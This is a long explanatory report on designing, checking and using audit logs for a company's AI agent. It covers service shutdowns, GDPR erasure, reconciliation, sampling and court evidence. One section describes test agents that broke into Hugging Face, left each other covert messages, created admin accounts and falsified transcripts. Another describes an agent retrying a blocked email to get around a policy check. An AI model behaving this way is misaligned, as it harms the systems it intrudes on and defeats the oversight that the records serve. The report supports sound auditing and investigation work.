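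A service that stores audit records can close before the records' retention term ends. Amazon's Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB), which kept an unchangeable journal of every change to a customer's data and let the customer verify it cryptographically, opened to customers in September 2019. AWS published advice on a replacement on 18 July 2024, according to AWS News Feed's *Replace Amazon QLDB with Amazon Aurora PostgreSQL for audit use cases* (2024), and support ended on 31 July 2025. A six-year term for a record written on the first day would have run past the end of support. In *Why has aws decided to abandon?*, a thread on AWS's forum, a developer who had built applications around QLDB complained that the time to move was very short. AWS's *Services in Full Shutdown* gives closing dates for many other products.

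AWS recommended replacing QLDB's journal with Aurora PostgreSQL, a conventional database, plus audit tables and separately stored logs. AWS's *Amazon Quantum Ledger Database (Amazon QLDB)* says only that this can replace some of QLDB's unique features. Vanhove (2024), in *Moving from Amazon Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) to ledger in Azure SQL*, points out that Aurora has no cryptographic verification. He works for Microsoft and was recommending its competing product, but the lack of verification matters for evidence. Noah (2025), a company, moved millions of ledger records from QLDB to Aurora and built its own audit trail. It wrote new records to both databases during the change and reports no downtime.

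Copying the rows in such a move is easier than proving that nobody altered them on the way. The new database can only verify what happens after the copy, so an altered record would look as genuine as the rest. Before the old service closes, Larkfield would need to export the full journal, run the old verification a final time in front of the witness, and have the witness sign a fingerprint of the export. After loading the data, it could compare the new rows with that export. Larkfield then has to keep the export and the old proofs until the last record in them expires. The whole process is much easier if the log never depended on one supplier's checking tool.

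### Erasing content without breaking the log

A locked log can also hold data that the law requires to be deleted. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions that include data needed to bring or defend a legal claim. Larkfield could probably use that exception to keep its record of who approved the bakery-17 deletion, but it would have a weaker case for keeping a support ticket in which the owner mentions an employee's illness.

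Larkfield can prepare for this by separating the content from the permanent log:

1. The gateway adds a salt, a long random value, to the content and hashes the two together.
2. It writes the hash to the permanent log.
3. It encrypts the salt and the content with a new random key and puts them in a separate store.
4. It sends the key to a key store outside both.

When the content must be deleted, two people approve destroying its encryption key. The encrypted copies remain, but nobody can read them. The hash chain still verifies because the log is unchanged.

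The salt matters because people can guess short pieces of data. There are ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that tries a billion hashes a second would get through them in ten seconds. If Larkfield's log held a plain hash of a customer's number, anyone with the log could recover the number. If the hash includes a secret random salt, even a correct guess won't match unless the guesser also has the salt.

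Several details can defeat this arrangement. In the Flight Recorder, destroying one entry's key has no effect while its batch key exists. Google Cloud does not let customers destroy a key in its key service while that key encrypts locked files whose term has not run out, so Larkfield would have to encrypt the content before uploading it, with keys it manages elsewhere. Larkfield would also have to destroy any backups of the key, which is in tension with the advice to keep several. The same ticket may also remain unencrypted in an employee's email or in the harness's debugging log.

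Public blockchains are the hardest version of this problem. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addresses them in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2025). Its general rule is to avoid putting personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. Under the guidelines, a blockchain's lifetime is not automatically an acceptable retention period, and technical impossibility does not excuse a failure to comply. The EDPB adopted the final version on 7 July 2026, according to PPC Land. In its account of the consultation, the EDPB (2026) rejects as a misreading the view that a blockchain's permanence overrides the GDPR.

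In the EDPB's view, a hash can itself be personal data. Even a salted or keyed hash counts, as does encrypted content, because someone may be able to link it to a person. Deleting the salt or key should make the hash unlinkable, provided that the secret hasn't leaked and the algorithm remains secure. Destroying a decryption key protects encrypted content only until someone breaks the encryption, which is a concern for a copy that will exist forever. The EDPB prefers that the blockchain hold only proof that the data existed, with the data itself stored elsewhere.

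The law is still unsettled on whether the leftover hash then becomes anonymous. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises the final text for giving no further guidance on this after *EDPS v Single Resolution Board*, a recent judgment of the EU's highest court. The court accepted that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. A witness that holds only Larkfield's checkpoints could make that argument more easily than Larkfield, which holds the keys. The EDPB is also consulting until 30 October 2026 on separate draft guidelines about anonymous data. Hunton's *EDPB adopts guidelines on anonymous data, web scraping and blockchain* (2026) summarises the draft's test as whether the data relates to a person who is or could be identified.

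Part of the guidelines does not cover blockchains that one organisation runs for itself, and Larkfield's log is even simpler. The GDPR still applies to it, so the company should treat its fingerprints as personal data until the keys are destroyed. It should also take names out of the permanent entries. The duty manager can appear as a random number, with the list of names kept in the erasable store. If Larkfield publishes a daily checkpoint on a blockchain, it should publish only the root of the tree, which covers thousands of salted entries, so outsiders cannot use it to test guesses about what they contain. When the term ends, Larkfield must also delete the old part of the log.

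Destroying a key can hide misconduct as effectively as deleting the record. Larkfield therefore treats it as a grade 4 action, and the gateway refuses it while a legal hold covers the entry. Each destruction adds an entry to the log with the number of the erased record, the legal reason, the time and the two people who approved it. An investigator who later finds unreadable content can look for that entry and, if it is missing, would have reason to ask who destroyed the key.

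## Checking the records and stating what they show

Larkfield should find a missing entry like that itself, while other records that could explain it still exist. That requires regular checks, because stored fingerprints can reveal a missing entry only if Larkfield compares them with the records. When a customer turns on integrity validation for CloudTrail, AWS delivers files of fingerprints, but according to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, the customer still has to run the comparison.

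### Six checks in order

Someone outside the logging team should run the checks in the order below. Comparing a log with the bank's records is of little use until they have confirmed that nobody has rewritten the log.

| Check | What it can reveal | How a failure appears | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare fingerprints with the witness's checkpoint | Entries that someone changed, removed or reordered after the checkpoint | The recomputed root differs from the witness's copy | Entries that nobody wrote or that were false from the start |
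| 2. Look for gaps in the sequence | Lost entries or whole files | Entry 43 follows entry 41, or the last number is lower than the signed count | Actions that never received a number |
| 3. Reconcile with the second writer in both directions | Actions without a record, and recorded actions that never took effect | An entry in one log has no partner in the other | Actions that both writers missed |
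| 4. Settle unresolved intents | Actions whose result nobody knows | An intent still has no outcome after its request has expired | Actions with no recorded intent |
| 5. Restore from a copy | Copies that are incomplete or unreadable | The restored log is shorter than the checkpoint's count, or its content will not decrypt | Faults in the copies that nobody restored |
| 6. Have an outsider reconstruct one action | Entries that only insiders understand | The outsider has to ask staff for help | A false record that tells a consistent story |

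The checker should get the checkpoint directly from the witness, not from Larkfield, and should read the result carefully. In CloudTrail, for example, AWS delivers an hourly digest file that lists that hour's log files and their hashes and includes the previous digest's signature, according to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*. The checking program works backwards from the latest digest and reports "hash value doesn't match" for a changed log file and "not found" for a missing one.

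If a digest's signature fails, the program cannot check the log files that digest lists. In AWS's sample output, one of 23 digests fails, yet the summary reports 63 of 63 log files as valid, apparently because it does not count the files from the failed hour. A manager who read only the last line would not know that an hour of logs had gone unchecked. The program also ignores files that no digest lists, so an intruder could add a false log file to the folder without causing an error.

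An hour with no log entries can mean that nothing happened or that the entries were lost. AWS's sample output includes hours with a valid digest but no log files, which is evidence that AWS had no log files to deliver. Larkfield's gateway can provide similar evidence by sending its ten-minute checkpoint even when the number of entries has not changed. The checker should also look for duplicate numbers, which can appear when a logger restarts after a crash and reuses an old count.

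To reconcile the gateway's log with the database host's, the checker has to match individual request numbers, because equal totals can hide errors. Suppose each log lists 22 deletions on the same day, but only the host lists bakery-17 and only the gateway lists florist-4. The totals agree, yet the gateway has no record of the first deletion, and the second may never have happened. Each day's logs should also overlap with the next day's by a few minutes at midnight. Otherwise, a deletion that the gateway sent at 23:59:58 and the host completed at 00:00:01 will look like a mismatch on both days.

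*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested what happens without such a comparison. After two AI models completed 48 runs of invented accounting tasks, Khatchadourian removed the first tool call, or all of them, from copies of the records. A format check accepted every altered record. A check for the names of required tools flagged only 24 of the 48, because the other 24 runs needed no tools. Comparison with a second record, which the program made as each tool finished, flagged all 48. Repeating the tasks did not expose the changes, because the altered records of repeated runs still agreed perfectly with each other. Both records came from the same process, so the experiment supports comparing records but doesn't test the value of an independent writer. The experiments by Dai and colleagues, which used a ledger outside the harness, are better evidence for that.

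The checker lists unresolved intents, which are actions whose results the gateway could not get from the host or bank. It should also list outcomes with no earlier intent, since these suggest that the gateway acted before recording anything.

*AS 2315*, a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditors of American listed companies, covers items that an auditor cannot examine. The auditor considers whether the conclusion would change if those items were wrong, and what their absence implies about the honesty of management or staff. One unresolved $12,000 payment may barely affect a report on Larkfield's yearly spending, but it prevents Larkfield from claiming that every approved payment went out exactly once.

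A test that restores a copy of the log should run on a machine with no access to the live log, because a program that fails to find a restored file might otherwise read the original. The checker then compares the restored log with the witness's checkpoint and decrypts some of the content. AWS's checking command cannot validate log files that have been moved or downloaded, so customers need their own tool for this test. Testing a different copy each time will eventually cover them all.

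Larkfield could test its records by giving an accountant from another company those for one randomly chosen deletion. The accountant would use them to write a page on what the agent deleted, who approved it, under which rule, what the agent had read, and what remains unknown. Every question the accountant has to ask Larkfield's staff reveals something missing from the records.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes a similar standard for records of decisions. A reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see what it can be relied on for, work through it again and challenge it. If the decision can't be worked through again, the record should include the reason. Brandes made 164 defective copies of three invented records and tested them with a program that checks a record's format. The program rejected every copy that lacked a required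 field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the scope were present but empty.

Real records can have similar weaknesses. Brandes also looked at 25 statements in which online platforms explained restrictions on content or accounts. Of these, 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. A language model coded the statements, and Brandes checked the coding.

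The outside auditor also needs a record of the agent's refused attempts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose first email is blocked by a policy check. The agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, the auditor cannot tell whether it was a routine email or an attempt to get around the block.

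### How many records to check

If a fraction *p* of a large number of actions lack a record, a random sample of *n* actions will include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 percent of actions lack a record, a random sample of 300 actions has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. A sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance. If one action in 1,000 lacks a record, a sample of 300 has a 26 percent chance, and the checker would need to sample about 3,000 to reach 95 percent.

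These figures apply only if the sample comes from a list that includes the unrecorded actions. If the checker draws 300 entries from Larkfield's own log, every one of them has a record, so the checker cannot find an omission. The PCAOB likewise says that an auditor looking for unrecorded sales should start from the shipping documents, because sampling the recorded sales cannot reveal them. For the same reason, Larkfield's checker should start from the bank's statement or the host's log.

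Many records can be missing even when a sample finds no gaps. Larkfield's agent takes about 90,000 grade 1 actions a day. If all 300 actions in a sample have records, up to about 900 of that day's actions could still lack one, at 95 percent confidence. Larkfield can probably accept that many missing records for product searches.

It cannot accept the same uncertainty for its 40 irreversible actions. If exactly one of them lacks a record, a sample of 10 has a 25 percent chance of including it. The checker would have to examine 38 of the 40 to raise that chance to 95 percent. If two lacked records, a sample of 10 would still have only a 44 percent chance of including at least one of them.

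Daily samples of 10 would almost certainly reveal a logger that lost one record every day for a month. But they would miss about three-quarters of the lost records, and the bakery's owner needs the record of her own deletion. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling. For Larkfield, that means all of grade 4, which a program can match in seconds, so staff need to review only the mismatches. A full check can still miss errors. For example, a program that matches payments by request number alone would accept a $1,200 log entry as a match for a $12,000 bank debit.

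### From one action to a general claim

These checks produce findings about particular entries, but customers usually hear broader claims, such as "a person approves every external email". The framework by Nian and colleagues starts with single actions. For each one, an auditor needs to know what happened, in what context, whether it followed the policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The auditor then classifies the action as compliant, in violation, or undecidable from the record. If a policy requires approval before a deletion but the log has no field for approvals, compliance is undecidable however many events the log contains.

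The framework also includes measurements, such as the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Nobody can calculate that share from the log alone, because the log doesn't show how many actions went unrecorded. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with stages of a task, since a stage missing from the log may not have happened. Signed entries are the highest of the four levels on their integrity scale, which has no separate level for a checkpoint held outside the company. An operator that can rewrite and re-sign its log could therefore get the top rating.

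The researchers propose an "Auditability Card", on which a developer answers six questions about an agent's records. Five cover the auditor's needs above, and the sixth covers what happens when logs are missing. The supporting experiments used the researchers' own tools, and they have not yet done a complete audit of a working system.

Zhao, one of the framework's creators, later extended it to claims about many actions. Before anyone reads the records, the operator and the auditor fix four things:

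- the policy and its version
- the actions and period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, who writes each one, and how the auditor can get them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails because it names none of these. Setting them early also prevents an operator from narrowing the claim after finding an unfavorable entry.

The auditor then gives the claim one of three verdicts. It is **contradicted** if the records establish that at least one action within its scope broke the policy. It is **supported** if there is evidence that the records capture every such action and each one followed the policy. Otherwise it is **undecidable**, and the auditor names the missing record.

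### The email claim in five states

Zhao demonstrates the method on the firm whose agent emails documents, using records constructed for teaching without running an agent. The firm's original statement is "a person approves every external email". The auditable version is that, in March 2026, every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment met version 3 of policy P-7, the firm's prior-approval rule. Each grant of approval must name the recipient and the attachment's hash.

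This version is narrower than the firm's statement. It leaves out emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. The verdict should always appear with the full claim, because a customer who read only "supported" might not realise this.

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A. Settings only | The agent may email any address, and its settings include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because settings do not show what the agent sent |
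| B. Three matching records | A person approved the grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the email at 10:02:15 with the same recipient and attachment hash | This email met the policy, but the others still need checking |
| C. Confirmation without a grant | The chat interface logged a user's confirmation and the gateway delivered the email, but a complete grant log has no matching grant | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
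| D. Lost log | The agent's entry names no grant, and the firm lost that hour of the grant log in a storage migration | This email is undecidable, and the loss is a separate record-keeping fault |
| E. Extra email | The agent's signed log passes its checks with three emails, but the gateway lists four | The fourth email is undecidable, because a person may have sent it from the shared account |

The auditor can settle the March claim with state C, even though the emails in states D and E remain undecidable. Without state C, the claim would lack support until the auditor had matched every delivery that month.

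The undecidable findings are useful because each one shows what to fix. The firm should put a shared request number on every email, have the gateway record which program sent it, and store checkpoints with another party. Zhao also suggests that the gateway check for a grant before delivery, which would have stopped the email in state C. If the firm had tested a restore before discarding its old storage, it might have saved the missing hour in state D.

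### Why one exception is enough

Suppose Larkfield claims that a person approved every irreversible action on a particular day. If the host's log shows one deletion by the agent and a complete grant log has no grant for it, the claim is false, whatever the other records show. But finding 40 approved actions does not prove the claim unless someone also shows that there were no other irreversible actions that day.

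The agent's own log cannot rule out that an action was left out of it. Supporting the claim that the agent took no other, unapproved action requires an independent record that would have been different if it had taken one.

Zhao applies the same reasoning to approvals. If only the agent records them, its log could be identical whether the duty manager approved a deletion or nobody did. An entry in the authorization server's log is also not enough to show that the deletion was approved if it doesn't name the database. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints cannot supply the missing evidence in either case.

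The contradiction in state C depends on a complete grant log because the violation is the absence of a grant. Other violations are easier to establish. If Larkfield's policy banned payments above $50,000, a bank record of a $60,000 debit by the agent would establish a violation even if the other logs were incomplete.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that the agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their records but never invent one. They also assume that the second writer accurately records what passes through it, and that neither the agent nor its team can control that writer or alter its log. Finally, they assume that an approval recorded for a signed-in account came from that account's holder, and that a complete log contains every event of its kind during the period.

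If one of these assumptions is wrong, the method can produce a confident but false verdict:

| What goes wrong | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Both the agent's log and the gateway's log lack an unapproved email | A false claim appears supported |
| The gateway attributes a person's email to the agent | A true claim appears contradicted |
| The authorization server loses a grant, but the auditor believes its log is complete | A true claim appears contradicted |
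| Someone else uses the approver's account, or the server's administrator backdates a grant | A false claim appears supported |
| The agent reports an email that it never sent | An action that never happened appears in scope, and may seem to contradict a true claim |

Reconciling the logs can reveal an invented email because the gateway has no matching delivery. If both writers collude to leave out the same email, their logs will still match, but a third writer with different interests, such as the recipient's mail provider, might expose the omission.

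Whether logs count as independent also depends on who is evaluating them. In the email case, the firm's identity team exports the grant log and its IT department exports the gateway log. Both are separate from the team that runs the agent. That may satisfy the firm's own auditor, but a customer may object that the same executives could instruct all three teams.

Zhao has not tested the method but proposes a test in which researchers plant known violations in complete records, delete fields or whole logs, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict. Larkfield could try this on copies of its own records. It should count correct "undecidable" answers too, because an auditor who guesses will sometimes be right by luck.

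### "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof"

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a tamper-evident record, "complete by construction", for every decision. This may mean that each record has all its fields or that every decision has a record. Either way, an action that bypasses the architecture could still go unrecorded.

Suppose Larkfield wants to claim that its logs for June 2027 are complete and tamper-proof. The auditor first has to treat these as two separate claims, because they need different evidence.

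| | Completeness | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Every irreversible action by the agent in June 2027 has an entry in the log | Nobody has changed, removed or reordered a June entry since the witness signed the checkpoint that covers it |
| Policy | Larkfield's record-keeping policy, version 4 | The same |
| Records and writers | The gateway's log, the database host's log and the bank's statement | The gateway's log and the witness's checkpoints |
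| Decision rule | Match every action in both directions; one confirmed action without an entry contradicts the claim | Recompute every root; one confirmed mismatch with an authentic checkpoint contradicts the claim |

At Larkfield's usual rate, the gateway's log would list 1,200 irreversible actions for the month: 660 deletions, 450 payments and 90 changes to the logging system. Suppose every deletion matches the host's log, every payment matches the bank's statement, and neither outside record lists any deletion or payment missing from the gateway's log. The auditor still can't determine whether the gateway's log is complete, because no outside party records changes to the logging system, and the host's log may omit deletions made by a command inside a database. The auditor should name both missing records in the verdict.

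Larkfield can still support part of the claim. The bank's statement covers every instant payment above $10,000 that left Larkfield's account there, so Larkfield can claim that all of those payments have log entries. This narrower claim relies on the bank's records being accurate, and it does not cover an account at another bank that is unknown to the auditor.

If every root matches, the integrity claim is supported too. That claim does not cover changes made before an entry's first checkpoint, or entries that were false from the start. Larkfield has to drop the term "tamper-proof", because no evidence can establish it. It could instead publish the two supported claims with their dates, name the bank and the witness, and state that it has no independent record of changes to its logging system. A buyer could then ask the bank and the witness for their records, and decide whether the missing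 record matters.

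## Using the records in an investigation or a court

A bank and Larkfield can both refuse a buyer's request for records. A court can compel them to hand the records over, but its order is of little use if routine deletion has already removed them or if only the company under suspicion can explain them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that they were probably its own.

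The companies made the connection by comparing records. According to *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had put in an outside storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

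Hugging Face later published a timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Much of the detail came from logs it found by luck. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the agents had taken over a server used by a customer of another provider and worked from there. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that server and matched them with its own. The timeline includes only the actions it could recover, so it doesn't show how many there were in total.

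A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed passwords and keys because the agents had encoded their traffic, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the technology company noze. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that safety filters on commercial AI models blocked analysis of the logs because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used an openly available model on its own computers. Larkfield should test its analysis tools on realistic records before it needs them.

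The published timelines also appear to conflict. According to noze, Hugging Face's timeline shows the agents running commands with full administrator rights on the outside server from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI lists the first confirmed access of that kind at 11:34. If both refer to the same server, the gap is more than seven hours. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI listed the earliest event it could confirm from its own evidence. A court deciding when OpenAI could have stopped its agents could not rely on the two summaries and would need the underlying logs.

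### What OpenAI kept and what outsiders could see

OpenAI had several chances to preserve evidence before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but decided not to stop it. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal server that supplies software packages, OpenAI took the server offline and preserved its storage. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July with a rebuilt server, which the agents then used to leave each other messages.

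On 20 July, staff disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI also reinstalled the compromised machines it knew of. Such steps are necessary to end an attack, but the contents of a reinstalled machine are lost unless someone copies them first.

OpenAI then invited three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

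| Evidence | What the researchers received | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' messages | A copy of 1.2 million entries, containing more than 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the server, so they could have deleted messages |
| Agents' transcripts | About 1,300, with the models' reasoning | Most lacked a little activity, and an unknown share ended early |
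| Times | An approximate start and end for each transcript | No times for individual actions |
| The main model involved | No access | OpenAI had shut it down and locked it away |
| OpenAI's systems | Datasets that OpenAI supplied, some at the researchers' request | No direct access |

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' earlier messages in May and their later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. All seven concerned the models, their instructions, the test and the agents' behaviour. None covered what OpenAI's staff knew or how they responded to the early alerts. Schneier asks why OpenAI does not face charges under America's computer crime law. A prosecutor would need evidence of what people at the company knew and intended, which this investigation was not designed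 to supply.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the work. The researchers state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings. These disclosures make the report more credible, but OpenAI still decided who could investigate and what they could examine.

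### Finding the gaps and estimating the times

The researchers used the agents' messages to test whether they had enough transcripts. At the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

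OpenAI then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for the agents' message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. They concluded that the set included transcripts from the agents behind well over 95 percent of the messages, but captured only a little over 90 percent of the activity. With one untraced message in a sample of 100, about 5 percent of all messages could still be untraceable. The test also could not detect messages deleted before OpenAI made the copy.

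Some actions also had no recorded time, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them all with the time and computing power available. The researchers looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between by spacing the steps evenly. If an agent saw the clock at 14:00 and again at 14:10, with 20 steps between, the method puts the fifth step at 14:02:30. If the first step took six minutes, that estimate is at least three and a half minutes too early.

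To measure the error, Wijk and colleagues hid known times and tried to predict them. Over about 139,000 attempts, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 percent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tended to occur close together, where estimating is easiest. At the researchers' request, OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions, and where the researchers had estimated the time, they were accurate to within a few minutes. That is precise enough to describe the course of a four-day attack, but often not to show whether an agent acted before or after somebody told it to stop. OpenAI would have been able to tell if each transcript entry had included a time.

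The researchers also had to rely on OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted. They saw no sign of redaction, but they could not compare the copies with the original storage. If an outside witness had held checkpoints from before 20 July, the researchers could have tested the claim. Agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, although OpenAI writes that no manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but readers outside OpenAI cannot check this.

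Many transcripts were so long that the researchers had AI agents read them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, another invented differences between two datasets, and a third played down an act of deception. The researchers caught these mistakes but expect they missed others.

Even with all this material, the accounts differ on motive. Hugging Face inferred from its logs that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report describes the attack the same way. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and concluded that most wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Hugging Face's logs are good evidence of which files the agents took, but they contain little about why the agents took them.

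### The Post Office prosecutions

In the British Post Office cases, protected records existed for years, but the prosecutor rarely used them. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. If Horizon showed more cash than a branch actually had, the Post Office usually demanded the difference from the subpostmaster. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters itself for theft, fraud or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon.

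Fujitsu kept an audit store of what happened at each Post Office counter, protected against alteration. The Post Office could request an extract, known as ARQ data after "audit record query". An expert could use the data to look for repeated transactions, payments that failed halfway, and entries the subpostmaster had not made. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. For many of the appellants, there was no sign that the Post Office had obtained ARQ data, and in other cases it had not disclosed or examined the data properly. Fujitsu charged for requests beyond a fixed number each year, which gave the Post Office a reason to limit them.

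Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, repeatedly asked through her lawyers for more information about Horizon. A jury convicted her of theft in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant. Her conviction was among the 39. Duncan Atkinson, a barrister who reviewed a sample of prosecutions for the public inquiry, also found repeated failures to pursue and disclose evidence about the system. In 2024, Parliament passed an act that quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

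The extracts could mislead. In 2013 Helen Rose, a Post Office investigator, looked into a reversed phone bill payment at the Lepton branch. Horizon had reversed it automatically after a connection failed, but the usual data did not make this clear. Rose warned that staff could misread the same kind of data in a prosecution.

An unaltered record can also be wrong. In the 2019 judgment in *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser described a fault named after the branch at Dalmellington. In 2015 the subpostmaster there tried to record receiving £8,000 in cash, but the screen stuck and the Post Office's Horizon system counted the money four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. A hash check would pass all four entries, because nobody changed them after Horizon wrote them. Comparing them with the record of the cash sent to the branch would show that three were false.

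Fraser also found that Fujitsu's staff could add transactions to a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the older version of Horizon, some of these could look as if the subpostmaster had made them. The name on an entry was therefore weaker evidence than courts had assumed.

### Presuming that the computer was right

Until April 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, after the Law Commission criticised it as burdensome and ineffective. Courts then applied the general presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

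When the Post Office presented a shortfall recorded by Horizon as evidence against a subpostmaster, the court presumed that the system had worked. The defendant needed evidence of a fault to challenge this, but Fujitsu held the fault reports and audit data, and the Post Office decided whether to ask for them. The prosecution still had to prove its case in principle, but many defendants had no practical way to test its most important evidence.

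Restoring section 69 might not have prevented this, because Fujitsu's staff were already giving statements in support of Horizon and one would probably have signed the necessary certificate. In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists sent the Ministry of Justice a more useful proposal, which would put the work on the party that has the information. The party relying on a system would first disclose the system's known faults, security arrangements and audit results. If these raised doubts, that party would have to prove that the faults did not affect the evidence.

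Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption. It wanted to separate evidence that software generates from simpler digital material such as text messages and photographs, so that routine cases would not need an expert. The consultation did not change the law, but Parliament may have acted since, so anyone preparing an English case would need to check.

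### What American and EU courts ask for

American federal courts treat a record's authenticity separately from the truth of its contents. EU law has a presumption for records in a qualified electronic ledger, which is a protected log run by an officially supervised provider that meets legal standards.

| Rule | What the party has to show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| US Rule 803(6), business records | Someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied its information, at about the time of the event, and the organisation made and kept such records routinely | The opponent can show that the source or method was untrustworthy |
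| US Rule 902(13), records that a system generates | A qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results | Whether this entry is true, and other objections to using it |
| US Rule 902(14), copies of data | A qualified person certifies that the copy matches the original, usually by comparing hashes | Whether the original was true or complete |
| EU Regulation 2024/1183, qualified ledgers | The record is in a qualified electronic ledger | The presumption covers order and integrity, but not truth or completeness |

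Rule 803(6) is an exception to the ban on hearsay, which is a person's out-of-court statement offered to prove that what was stated is true. An automatic entry may not be hearsay, because no person made it. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court took that view of map coordinates generated by Google Earth. In the bakery-17 dispute, the database host's automatic reply might fall outside the hearsay rule, while a reason typed by Larkfield's duty manager would need an exception. A customer's complaint in the same log is even harder to admit, because the customer had no duty to report accurately to Larkfield.

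Whether a record is made routinely also matters. An entry that the gateway writes for every deletion fits Rule 803(6) much better than an explanation that an agent writes on request after a loss, such as the PocketOS agent's confession.

Rules 902(13) and (14), in force since December 2017, let a party establish authenticity with a written certificate instead of a witness. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate. If Larkfield's engineer certifies that a copied log has the same hash as the original, the court can accept the log as a true copy. The bakery's owner can still argue that the original recorded the wrong approver.

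Proposed Rule 707 addresses machine output that works like an expert's opinion. A party offering such output without an expert would have to show that it passes Rule 702's tests for expert evidence, which require enough data and a reliable method reliably applied. These tests would probably apply to an AI program's conclusion that an agent had intended to deceive Larkfield, but not to an entry showing that a request arrived at 10:02:21. Wijk and colleagues found errors in their own AI analysis, which shows why a court should check whether such conclusions are reliable. The proposal was open for public comment until February 2026. If it passes every later stage, it could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

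In the EU, a court must presume that the records in a qualified ledger are in the right order and unaltered, unless someone proves otherwise. Larkfield's own hash chain does not get this presumption, though a court cannot reject it solely because it is electronic or unqualified. If Horizon had used a qualified ledger, the presumption would have covered all four Dalmellington entries, including the three false ones.

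Larkfield could not prove that the owner of bakery-17 had closed her account, even with the witness's checkpoint, the host's log and the grant. The court would need her emails and the support ticket, and perhaps her testimony.

### Preparing before anyone asks

Larkfield should be able to carry out a preservation order within hours. The on-call engineer needs the authority to stop routine deletion without waiting for a lawyer or a senior manager. The engineer then copies the logs, the memory of affected machines and the current settings before anyone cleans up. Larkfield should also have letters ready asking the database host, the bank, the model provider and the witness to keep their records.

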